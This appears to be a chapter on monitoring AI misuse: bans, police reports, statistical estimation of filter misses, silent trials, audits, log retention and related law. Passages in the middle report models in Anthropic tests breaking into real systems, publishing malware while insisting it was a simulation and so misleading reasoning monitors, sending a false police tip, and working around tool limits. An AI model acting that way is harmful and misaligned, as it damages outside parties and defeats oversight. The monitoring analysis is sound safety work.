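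It's hard to judge from outside whether banning hundreds of users without reporting any of them was a mistake. It would be reasonable if they were curious teenagers and crime writers, but alarming if even one had bought ingredients. Intent is hard to establish even from a detailed record. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use and blocked several accounts whose owners had hidden the purpose of their work. According to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026), the people in the company's case studies were working scientists, and the company couldn't be certain that they meant any harm.

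A ban by itself does little about a person who really is dangerous. It removes one source of help, but the company can then no longer see what that person is planning.

### Where to set the threshold

The usual argument for a duty to warn starts from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. An AI company may likewise be the only one that knows about a threat. Supporters of a duty would say that missing an attack in which people die is worse than wrongly reporting someone, who would lose some privacy and perhaps have a few unpleasant hours.

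A report can have much more serious consequences than that. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet, and his guilt is still in dispute. In *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, Constantin (2026) describes another Florida case, in which deputies arrested a woman at home after Anthropic reported a chat where she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. Her threat may have been serious, but people also write things to chatbots that they would never do.

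Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) also objects that people who know a company may report them could hide their violent thoughts. A chatbot then couldn't steer them towards help, and reviewers wouldn't see the warning signs. US law lets companies disclose users' data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no standard for when they should. Companies therefore decide under their own private policies which conversations reach the police, and many users would reasonably call that surveillance.

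To see how the threshold affects both kinds of mistake, suppose 3,600 users a year describe violence to the imaginary chatbot, and one of them is planning an attack.

| Threshold for a report | Harmless people reported | Chance of reporting the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Low: reviewers wrongly report 5% of harmless users | 180 | 80% |
| High: reviewers wrongly report 0.5% of harmless users | 18 | 40% |

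With the high threshold, the company reports 162 fewer people to the police, but the chance of missing the planner rises from 20% to 60%. Nearly everyone the company reports is harmless under either threshold, so the police response matters a great deal. A low threshold is much easier to defend if a report leads to a conversation with a mental health worker than if it leads to an armed raid.

Legal liability could push the reporting threshold too low. If courts punish companies for failing to report attackers but not for reporting harmless people, a company's safest policy is to report almost anything. A better law would require a careful, documented review and hold companies responsible for skipping it. It would also allow steps short of calling the police. OpenAI already alerts parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and in April it announced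 that adults would be able to name a trusted contact.

### Reports of child sexual abuse

OpenAI reports child sexual abuse roughly 300 times as often as it reports violence to the police. It sent 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. NCMEC reviews each report and passes it to law enforcement.

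The threshold is easier to apply here, because known abuse images can be recognised without guessing the user's intent. Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports in the same six months. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that detects new abuse images, and 193 concerned other dangers such as grooming.

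These totals don't equal the number of offenders. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image, and it counts supplementary reports too. A rise in the totals may also come from better detection. Anthropic described only hash matching in its report for early 2025 and has since added a classifier.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals every six months. The first column of this table comes from Anthropic (2025), the second from Anthropic (2026), and the third from the July 2026 update that also contains the child safety figures.

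| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1,450,000 | 11,400,000 |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of bans appealed | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Either Anthropic made more mistakes per ban or it became more willing to admit them. The totals combine bans for different reasons, including using Claude from an unsupported country and seeking dangerous help. A large batch of fake accounts could also raise the number of bans without affecting many real people.

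The 42,000 successful appeals are 0.4% of bans, but the share of wrongful bans is probably higher, because some innocent people never appeal. If the other banned users were innocent as often as those who appealed, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong, but the true number is probably far lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. To narrow the range, a company could take a random sample of bans and have new reviewers judge the accounts without knowing the original decision.

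Users in the EU have a legal right to challenge some of these decisions through the company's own complaints system. OpenAI's published enforcement figures list warnings under "suspension" and count each action separately when one item leads to several, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. A user who got a warning and later lost the account over the same item could therefore appear twice.

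### Return after a ban

A person whose account is banned may open another one with a clean record. At the imaginary service, a typical abuser who does this takes about 13 days to collect eight flags again and sends eight or nine violating requests in that time. A more careful abuser could go unnoticed for much longer. If the team links the new account to the old one, it can act on the first new flag.

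Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. Anthropic began asking for identity documents in a few situations in 2026, partly to prevent abuse, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. But the checks also burden honest users who have to pass them, and a banned user can still borrow someone else's documents.

Counting the returning users a company catches is a poor way to measure whether its bans hold, because the count leaves out everyone who returned unnoticed. The shooter's second account would not have appeared in that count until the police named her. A team can get better evidence by banning some of its own test accounts and having staff try to return, first with the same payment card and device and then with new ones. It should also check whether a new account starts with an empty history, since that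 determines how long a returning abuser can go unnoticed.

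## Using logs to find what the filter missed

The filter at the imaginary chatbot service misses 100 violating requests a day. The log contains all of them but doesn't distinguish them from the 994,005 acceptable requests that the filter also let through. Reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests a day will find a miss about once every ten days.

At two minutes per request, a month of this takes about 1,000 hours and should turn up about three misses. Three misses scale up to an estimate of 99 a day, which is very close to the true number. But the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 290, so the team knows only that the filter catches between 76% and 98% of violating requests.

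### Sampling by filter score

The filter's own scores can narrow the search. With a threshold of 0.5, an unflagged request that scored 0.45 is much more likely to be a miss than one that scored 0.01. The team can therefore split the unflagged requests by score and read a larger share of the high-scoring ones, which statisticians call stratified sampling. To estimate the total, it scales up the misses found in each group by the share of the group that it read:

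estimated misses = sum over groups of (requests in group / requests read) × misses found

Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests contain 70 of the day's 100 misses, and the team reads 2,000 requests from each group.

| | 10,000 highest-scoring | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged requests | 10,000 | 984,105 |
| Actual misses | 70 | 30 |
| Requests read | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Misses found on a typical day | 14 | 0 |
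| Each miss found counts as | 5 | 492 |
| Estimated misses | 70 | 0 |
| Misses that the sample can't rule out | 42 to 117 | Up to nearly 1,500 |

The method works well for the high-scoring group, but finding no misses in a sample of the rest is very weak evidence that there are few. If a sample of 2,000 requests contains no misses, then by the rule of thumb for a perfect score, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, or nearly 1,500 misses in a group this large. With that many misses, the filter would be catching only about 37% of violating requests.

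The formula gives the right total on average, but almost never on a particular day. On about 94% of days, reviewers find nothing in the low-scoring group and the estimate is around 70. On most of the others, they find one miss, which counts as 492, and the estimate is about 560. Combining a month of samples makes the estimate much more reliable. In 60,000 low-scoring requests, the team would find about two misses, which suggests 33 misses a day in that group, with a range of 4 to 118. This assumes that neither the filter nor the traffic changed during the month.

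A team that wants examples for improving the filter should read mostly high-scoring requests, because reviewers find a miss for every 143 they read in that group, compared with one in about 33,000 elsewhere. To estimate the total number of misses, the team should instead read mostly low-scoring requests, because most of the uncertainty is in that group. Neyman allocation, a standard rule, divides the reading in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the group's requests that are misses. Here it would assign only about 530 of the 4,000 readings to the high-scoring group.

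The weights also multiply the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly label one in 1,000 acceptable requests as violating, they will record two false misses among 2,000 low-scoring requests, which add 984 to the estimate. A second person should therefore confirm every miss. To measure how often reviewers overlook real violations, the team can mix known violating requests into the sample. If reviewers recognise only 80% of them, the team should divide its estimate by 0.8.

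Reading 4,000 requests a day is full-time work for about 26 people. An AI model could do most of the reading, but its errors get the same weights, so people still have to check whatever it flags.

### Finding misses with low scores

Some violating requests get a score near zero because the filter doesn't recognise them, but a different detector may catch them. In the earlier example of open and disguised requests, the input filter missed 100 violating requests a day, and the output filter would have flagged 50 of the resulting responses. Reviewers could find those 50 by reading the exchanges that only the output filter flagged.

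Two detectors also allow an estimate of what neither of them found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals:

estimated total = (caught by first × caught by second) / caught by both

In that example, the input filter catches 900 violating requests and the output filter catches 800, with 750 caught by both. The estimated total is 900 × 800 / 750 = 960, but the true number is 1,000. Together the filters catch 950, so the formula implies that 10 got past both, but 50 actually did. The method assumes the filters' errors are independent, but both filters are weak on disguised requests, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. A detector that works differently, such as one that reads the whole conversation or looks for coordinated accounts, would probably share fewer of the filter's weaknesses.

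User reports help mainly with content that upset or endangered the person who received it. Someone who asked for a fake bank message and got it has no reason to complain. Tips from victims and other companies are better for finding that kind of misuse because they start from harm outside the service. One tip can lead the team to an account's history, including violating requests that the filter scored near zero, and the team can then search for similar wording from other accounts. But reports and tips aren't a random sample, so the team can't use them in the formula.

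### Anthropic's searches of its stored records

Companies seldom publish estimates of what their filters miss in live traffic. Some of the most detailed figures on searching stored records come from Anthropic. In 2026, it looked for cases where its models had reached the real internet during hacking tests that were meant to run in closed simulations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online.

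Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did in a test. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. But the AI agent Anthropic used for the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of them recorded a fourth incident, from January, and had been in storage for about seven months.

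Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

That is reassuring, but less than the size of the search suggests. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Claude also never reviewed the other 472 million transcripts. Even if a sample of 10,000 of them contained no incidents, there could still be as many as about 140,000 in the full set. A better check would be to plant artificial incidents of several kinds in the transcripts and count how many reach the second stage.

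### Reading blocked requests

False alarms are much easier to estimate than misses, because the team only has to look among the 5,895 flagged requests. If reviewers read a random 200 of them, they should find about 31 real violations, which puts precision between 11% and 21%. They also learn which users the filter wrongly flags. If half the false alarms in one week come from nurses asking about overdoses, the team knows to fix how the filter handles those questions.

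Reviewers who know that the filter blocked a request may be inclined to agree with that decision. The team can avoid this by mixing blocked and allowed requests and hiding the filter's decisions from reviewers.

### Silent trials and replay

Before replacing a filter, a team can run the new one alongside the old one. Both score every request, but only the old filter can block anything. This table shows invented data for one day of such a trial.

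| | Violating | Acceptable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters flag | 870 | 1,500 | 2,370 |
| Only the old filter flags | 30 | 3,495 | 3,525 |
| Only the new filter flags | 60 | 1,500 | 1,560 |
| Neither flags | 40 | 992,505 | 992,545 |

At first the team knows only the last column. To compare the filters, it needs to read only the requests they disagree on. If reviewers read 500 from each of the two middle rows, they should find about 4 violating requests that only the old filter flagged and 19 that only the new one flagged. Scaled to all the requests in those rows, that is roughly 30 and 60 a day. The new filter therefore catches about 30 more violating requests a day and raises about 2,000 fewer false alarms, so it is clearly better. The trial should run for a week or two, since an estimate based on 4 requests is rough. The trial can't reveal the 40 violating requests that both filters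 miss.

Unlike a test set, a silent trial measures the new filter's speed under real traffic. But it doesn't show how people will respond when the filter blocks them. Abusers reword refused requests, so the filter may do worse once it starts blocking.

Replaying stored traffic through a new filter is faster than a live trial, because the team can run a month of requests in a few hours. It can also include old incidents that may not happen again during a trial. The replay has to give the filter the same input it would have had at the time, including earlier messages and system instructions.

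Anthropic tested its monitors against its hacking incidents in this way. It concluded that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. The cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and the classifiers in its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two.

Another group of new monitors, which read the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed what Anthropic considers the most worrying incident. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognise a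 real system. This suggests that at least one monitor should see only the actions and their results, so that the model's explanation can't mislead it.

### Watching for drift

A filter can get worse without any obvious fault when its maker updates it or users change how they write. The simplest warning sign is a change in the flag rate, the share of all requests that the filter flags. At the imaginary service, that rate is about 0.59%.

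But the overall rate isn't very sensitive. The faulty update described earlier, which halved the number of violating requests caught, would lower it by only 8%. Strong flags, those with scores above 0.9, give a much clearer signal. Normally there are 650 a day, 550 of them correct, and the same fault would reduce the total to 375, a drop of 42%.

A common measure of drift would miss this fault completely. The population stability index compares the share of requests in each score band before and after:

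index = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index here is about 0.0002 when calculated with bands for strong flags, weak flags and no flag. Teams commonly treat anything below 0.1 as stable. The index can detect changes that affect a lot of traffic, but violating requests are too rare to raise it much.

When a rate changes, the team has to find out whether the filter or the traffic caused it. It can do this by running the same few hundred stored requests through the filter every day. If their scores change, somebody has changed the filter. A rise in live flags without a change in these scores means the traffic has changed, perhaps because abuse has increased or a film has people asking about bank robberies. A growing number of requests just below the threshold deserves particular attention, since it may mean that abusers have learned to word requests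 to get past the filter.

### Reconstructing an incident

After a serious miss, the team gathers every record of the conversation, puts them in order and reruns the decision with the same filter, policy and model versions. It then changes one thing at a time. In the case of the fake bank message for a staff exercise, the input filter read only the latest message and scored it 0.31. If the score rises above 0.5 when the filter also reads the three earlier messages, the team has probably found the cause.

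Anthropic's hacking incidents show how misleading a first reading of the log can be. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were part of a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the transcript, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and acknowledges that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions from what the model wrote about its beliefs.

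Reruns can also show when a safe outcome was due to luck. In another of the incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped attacking. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases. Someone reading only the original log could have concluded that a safeguard had worked.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", but left no name or contact details (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*).

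Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", but they hadn't noticed the tip either until Anthropic contacted them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, where it had gone to spam without reaching an investigator.

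Both organisations therefore had a record of the tip, but neither knew about it for more than two months. Anthropic could quote the message in its October report, so the logging probably worked. Either nobody had searched the record or the searches were for something else. The company had published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts earlier in September, but that search was for break-ins, and filling in a form on a public website is not a break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another search of test transcripts, for models that had escaped from their closed test environments. That search found none in tests run with the company's own containment software, and it could also have missed the police tip, because submitting a form is not an escape.

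The model's instructions had a similar gap. According to ABC News, they prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms in general. A monitor that only checked whether the model obeyed them might have found nothing wrong. A cruder check, listing every form the model sent to an outside website, would probably have exposed the problem within days.

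The October report covered other unintended actions. Models used basic software flaws to run commands, worked around limits to reach restricted data, and used link shorteners to get past length limits in their tools. They also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, none of which went through. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal. It also turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

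How quickly a team finds a problem depends on how much of the relevant traffic reviewers read. Suppose a new trick causes one extra miss a day at the imaginary service. If those misses score high, where reviewers read one request in five, the team will find one after about 5 days on average. If they score low, where reviewers read one in 492, it will take about 16 months.

### Turning misses into test items

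The team should add each confirmed miss to the test set to check whether the next version of the filter catches it. They should also add an acceptable request on the same topic, or they may fix the miss by making the filter block the whole topic. Some of the misses should go into the secret part of the test set and stay out of training.

Misses found in the logs need to be scored separately from the original test set. If a filter catches 900 of 1,000 violating items and the team adds 100 confirmed misses, measured recall falls from 90% to 82% even though the filter hasn't changed. Misses found by looking for high filter scores are also unusually close to the threshold, so a small adjustment may catch most of them without catching any misses that scored near zero.

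### What an outside auditor can check

A company that audits its own logs chooses what to search for, who reads the results and what to publish. An outside auditor can check much of this work, but some of it still depends on trust.

| Question | What the auditor can do | What still depends on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is the log complete? | Send requests from ordinary accounts and look for them in the log | That the company also logs routes the auditor doesn't know about |
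| Has anyone altered it? | Recalculate the chained hashes and compare them with earlier copies | That the software wrote accurate records in the first place |
| Is the estimate of misses right? | Draw a new sample and label it without seeing the filter's decisions | That the company removed nothing before the auditor drew the sample |
| Does the filter perform as claimed? | Replay the sample through the filter | That customers get the same version |
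| Did staff act on what they found? | Compare flags with review decisions | That staff wrote down their real reasons |

Sending test requests from ordinary accounts is an especially useful check because the company can't tell which requests to treat carefully. If the log omits 1% of requests at random, a set of 300 test requests would very probably include at least one that is missing from the log.

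METR's investigation of the hacking incidents is an example of fairly broad access. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. The arrangement was useful before the investigation began, because while preparing the records Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, which lets people it didn't choose check its interpretation.

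More outside audits should follow. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed on dates for carrying out the AI accord they signed in September. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

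The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording fits the hacking incidents and perhaps the police tip, but it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that helps a user commit fraud. An auditor could do everything the wording requires without estimating how many violating requests a company's filters miss. The companies could make that estimate possible by letting their auditors randomly sample the logs of customer traffic, including requests that no filter flagged.

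## Privacy, security and legal limits on keeping logs

An auditor who draws a random sample of the imaginary chatbot's unflagged traffic will read nearly 10,000 acceptable requests for every miss. Some of those requests will discuss private matters such as an illness, a divorce or a debt. Keeping fuller logs for longer lets a team catch more abuse, but it also exposes more private text to thieves, courts and curious employees.

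A company that deletes logs quickly may miss problems that take months to find. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and about seven months to find its fourth hacking incident, both in records of its own tests. If they had been in unflagged customer traffic that Anthropic deleted after 30 days, it could not have found either.

Keeping logs for less time also makes careful abusers harder to find. At the imaginary service, a limit of six flags in 30 days finds 46% of the accounts that send only five violating requests a month, and wrongly selects about 84 ordinary accounts. If the service deleted everything after a week, it would need a weekly limit. A limit of four flags a week would find only about 16% of the careful abusers and wrongly select about 65 ordinary accounts over the month.

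### How long providers keep conversations

AI providers usually keep business customers' text for 30 days. They usually keep personal chats until the user deletes them, and can keep flagged text much longer.

| Service | Ordinary text | Flagged text | With a zero-retention contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | No fixed limit | Not offered |
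| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in the abuse log | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Nothing, except images that may show child sexual abuse |
| Claude, personal plans | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Not offered |
| Claude API | 30 days under the standard setting | Up to 2 years | Nothing, except flagged text and text sent to the strongest models |
| Google Cloud, Google's own models | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Up to 30 days | Nothing, if Google approves an opt-out |

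The ChatGPT retention periods come from OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), and Google's come from the September 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*. The rest come from policies in effect in late 2026.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep de-identified copies of users' chats for up to five years if they let it train on them. When a user rates an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic also keeps the data attached to that feedback for five years.

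The 30 days in the second row apply only to the log OpenAI keeps to detect abuse. Some features of its API also need to store text to work. A conversation saved through one of them stays until the deployer deletes it, so a deployer that promises its users deletion after 30 days has to check every feature it uses.

### Zero-retention contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider deletes a customer's text as soon as it has answered the request. These contracts appeal to banks, hospitals and law firms, but they have exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns that the company may keep flagged text for up to two years even under such a contract. The contract also doesn't cover features that need storage, such as batch processing. Anthropic doesn't block these features for customers with zero-retention contracts, so a programmer who switches one on may not realise that Anthropic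 will store the data.

The biggest exception began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic started to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company needs the text to detect attacks spread across many requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes Anthropic's risk report, in which the company predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

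OpenAI agrees that checking each request separately is no longer enough. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI announced in August. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text to appeal.

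Anthropic announced a similar system in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, who can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the text. Until the system is ready, some customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

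The two companies' policies are more similar than these announcements suggest. OpenAI reserves the right to refuse ordinary zero retention to particular customers for particular models. It may then keep their text in an encrypted log that its staff can't normally read. It may instead keep the text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

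Logs held by the customer work well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose access key has been stolen wants to know, and it already has staff cleared to read its confidential records. The arrangement is much weaker when the customer is the abuser, as in the distillation campaigns, because the abuser would review its own flags. Under OpenAI's version, OpenAI at least learns that something may be wrong, but it can't read the text to check whether the signal is a false alarm. At the imaginary service, more than five in six individual flags are false alarms.

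Neither system changes anything for people on personal chatbot plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans.

### Leaks

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it, but Wiz couldn't tell whether anyone else had found it first.

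A much larger leak came to light in early 2026. A security researcher told the news site 404 Media that he could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions to other companies' models. The app's maker had misconfigured its database. The model providers' 30-day limits did not protect these messages, because they were stored in the app maker's own database.

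People can also expose conversations without realising it. In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok after users pressed a button to share them. Many users probably thought that only the person they sent the link to could read the conversation.

None of these cases required a sophisticated attack. After every change to how its log is stored, a team can check for the same faults by trying to open the log from outside its network without a password.

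### The court orders in the New York Times case

Courts can override a retention policy. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduces their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output it would otherwise delete.

The order to preserve user data covered most ChatGPT users' chats, including deleted ones, although these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It didn't cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans or text sent under zero-retention contracts, which OpenAI had never stored. OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to reconsider, and he refused in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he accepted the inference that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT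 to infringe copyright.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still has to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also has to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to web domains listed by the publishers. According to OpenAI, only a small legal and security team can open the stored data.

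The publishers also wanted to read the conversations, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* states that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them. The publishers later asked for 120 million, and they and OpenAI settled on a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then tried to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports.

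Stein's reasoning could matter to any company that stores chats. OpenAI had compared the logs to wiretapped phone calls, but according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, Stein found the privacy interest weaker here because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. He also found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting who could see the logs gave enough protection.

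Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe these conversations as anonymous and recently discovered.

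In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, kept deleting them after the May order, and therefore had to replace about 5% of the agreed sample. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it had no tools for searching its logs when it did. OpenAI rejects the publishers' account of the case more generally. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question by early November.

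Governments ask for logs too. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. The figures don't show how many people each request covered.

### What each protection costs in detection

Software can redact names, phone numbers and similar details before it saves a request, but it will miss some. Suppose 5% of the imaginary service's 30 million monthly requests contain one such detail and the software removes 99% of them. The log would still gain 15,000 requests with identifying details each month. Redaction would also prevent the team from connecting two accounts that give the same phone number, or telling whether a threat names a real person. The filters should therefore check the original text before it is redacted, so that the team can at least store accurate scores.

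Too much redaction can make a log useless. OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the 20 million conversations, or about a thousand per conversation. According to the News Plaintiffs, Judge Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions about five weeks later.

**Pseudonymous identifiers.** The team can replace each account name with a code and give a separate group the key that connects codes to people. This weakens detection only slightly, because the team can still count the flags for each code. Investigators need the key only to ban someone, compare payment details or contact the police, though waiting for it could be dangerous if a threat is urgent. The codes give users limited protection, since people often reveal who they are in what they write. Changing the codes every month would protect users better, but someone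 who collected three flags in late October and three more in early November would then look like two people, neither of whom had reached the limit of six.

**Restricted and recorded access.** By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations it stores under its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in particular circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. This discourages snooping and needn't reduce detection much. The rules should also let reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations, with identifiers hidden, so that they can look for unsafe content the automated checks missed. Access rules don't protect the logs from a court order or from an intruder who copies the whole database.

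A team can delete ordinary text quickly and store flagged text for longer, but most flags are false alarms. If the imaginary service stored all flagged requests for two years, it would hold about 4.3 million, of which 3.6 million would be acceptable. Nurses asking about overdoses and novelists writing about murder would have more of their text stored than other users. The team could instead keep flagged text for 30 days and extend that only if a reviewer confirms a violation or the account is under investigation. The main loss in detection is unsafe text that the filter missed, because the team deletes it along with the ordinary text. If a victim reports a scam after two months, the team may have nothing to search.

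**Scores without text.** Anthropic keeps the safety scores of flagged chats for up to seven years, much longer than the text. If the imaginary service deleted text after a week but kept scores for 30 days, it could still find 46% of the careful abusers. But reviewers would have only the last week's text, so they couldn't tell whether earlier flags were correct. The team also couldn't replay old requests through a new filter, and a banned user who appealed late couldn't get a proper review. Scores can be sensitive too, since a record of repeated high scores for self-harm reveals a lot about a person's health.

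The most private option is to keep only totals, such as the number of strong flags each day. The team would notice if a faulty update cut that number sharply, but it couldn't identify abusive accounts or read the requests behind the drop to investigate it.

### When the provider has no log at all

When people download a model and run it on their own computers, their requests never reach the model's developer. The developer can't log the requests, ban an abusive user or add a filter later. The refusals it trained into the model remain, but someone with a copy can train them away. A business that runs a downloaded model for its customers can keep its own log, but the developer won't see that log.

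The same applies to models built into phones. A filter on the phone can block a request, but the developer learns about it only if the phone sends a report. If the phone has no connection or the user has turned reporting off, the developer can't even count the blocked requests.

Ordinary encryption protects a conversation on its way to the provider's servers, but the provider can usually read it there, because the model needs decrypted text to answer. Some services, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, decrypt the text only inside sealed hardware that their own staff can't inspect, and erase it after answering. A filter can run inside this hardware too, but nobody can check its decisions afterwards, so a team has to rely much more on tests before release.

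### What the law requires

AI and privacy laws impose several kinds of duty, and a company can meet one while breaking another. For example, a duty to report dangerous incidents doesn't necessarily require a company to store conversations.

| Law | Duty to log | Duty to test | Duty to report | Duty to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, for at least six months | Yes | Serious incidents | No |
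| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | No fixed period for user conversations | Yes, including adversarial tests | Serious incidents | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | No general duty to log conversations | Security measures only | Breaches of personal data | Yes, once the data is no longer needed |
| California's SB 53 | No | Developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks | Critical safety incidents | No |
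| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | No | No | Yearly count of referrals to crisis services | No |
| US federal law on child sexual abuse material | Only what the company reports, for one year | No | Yes | No |

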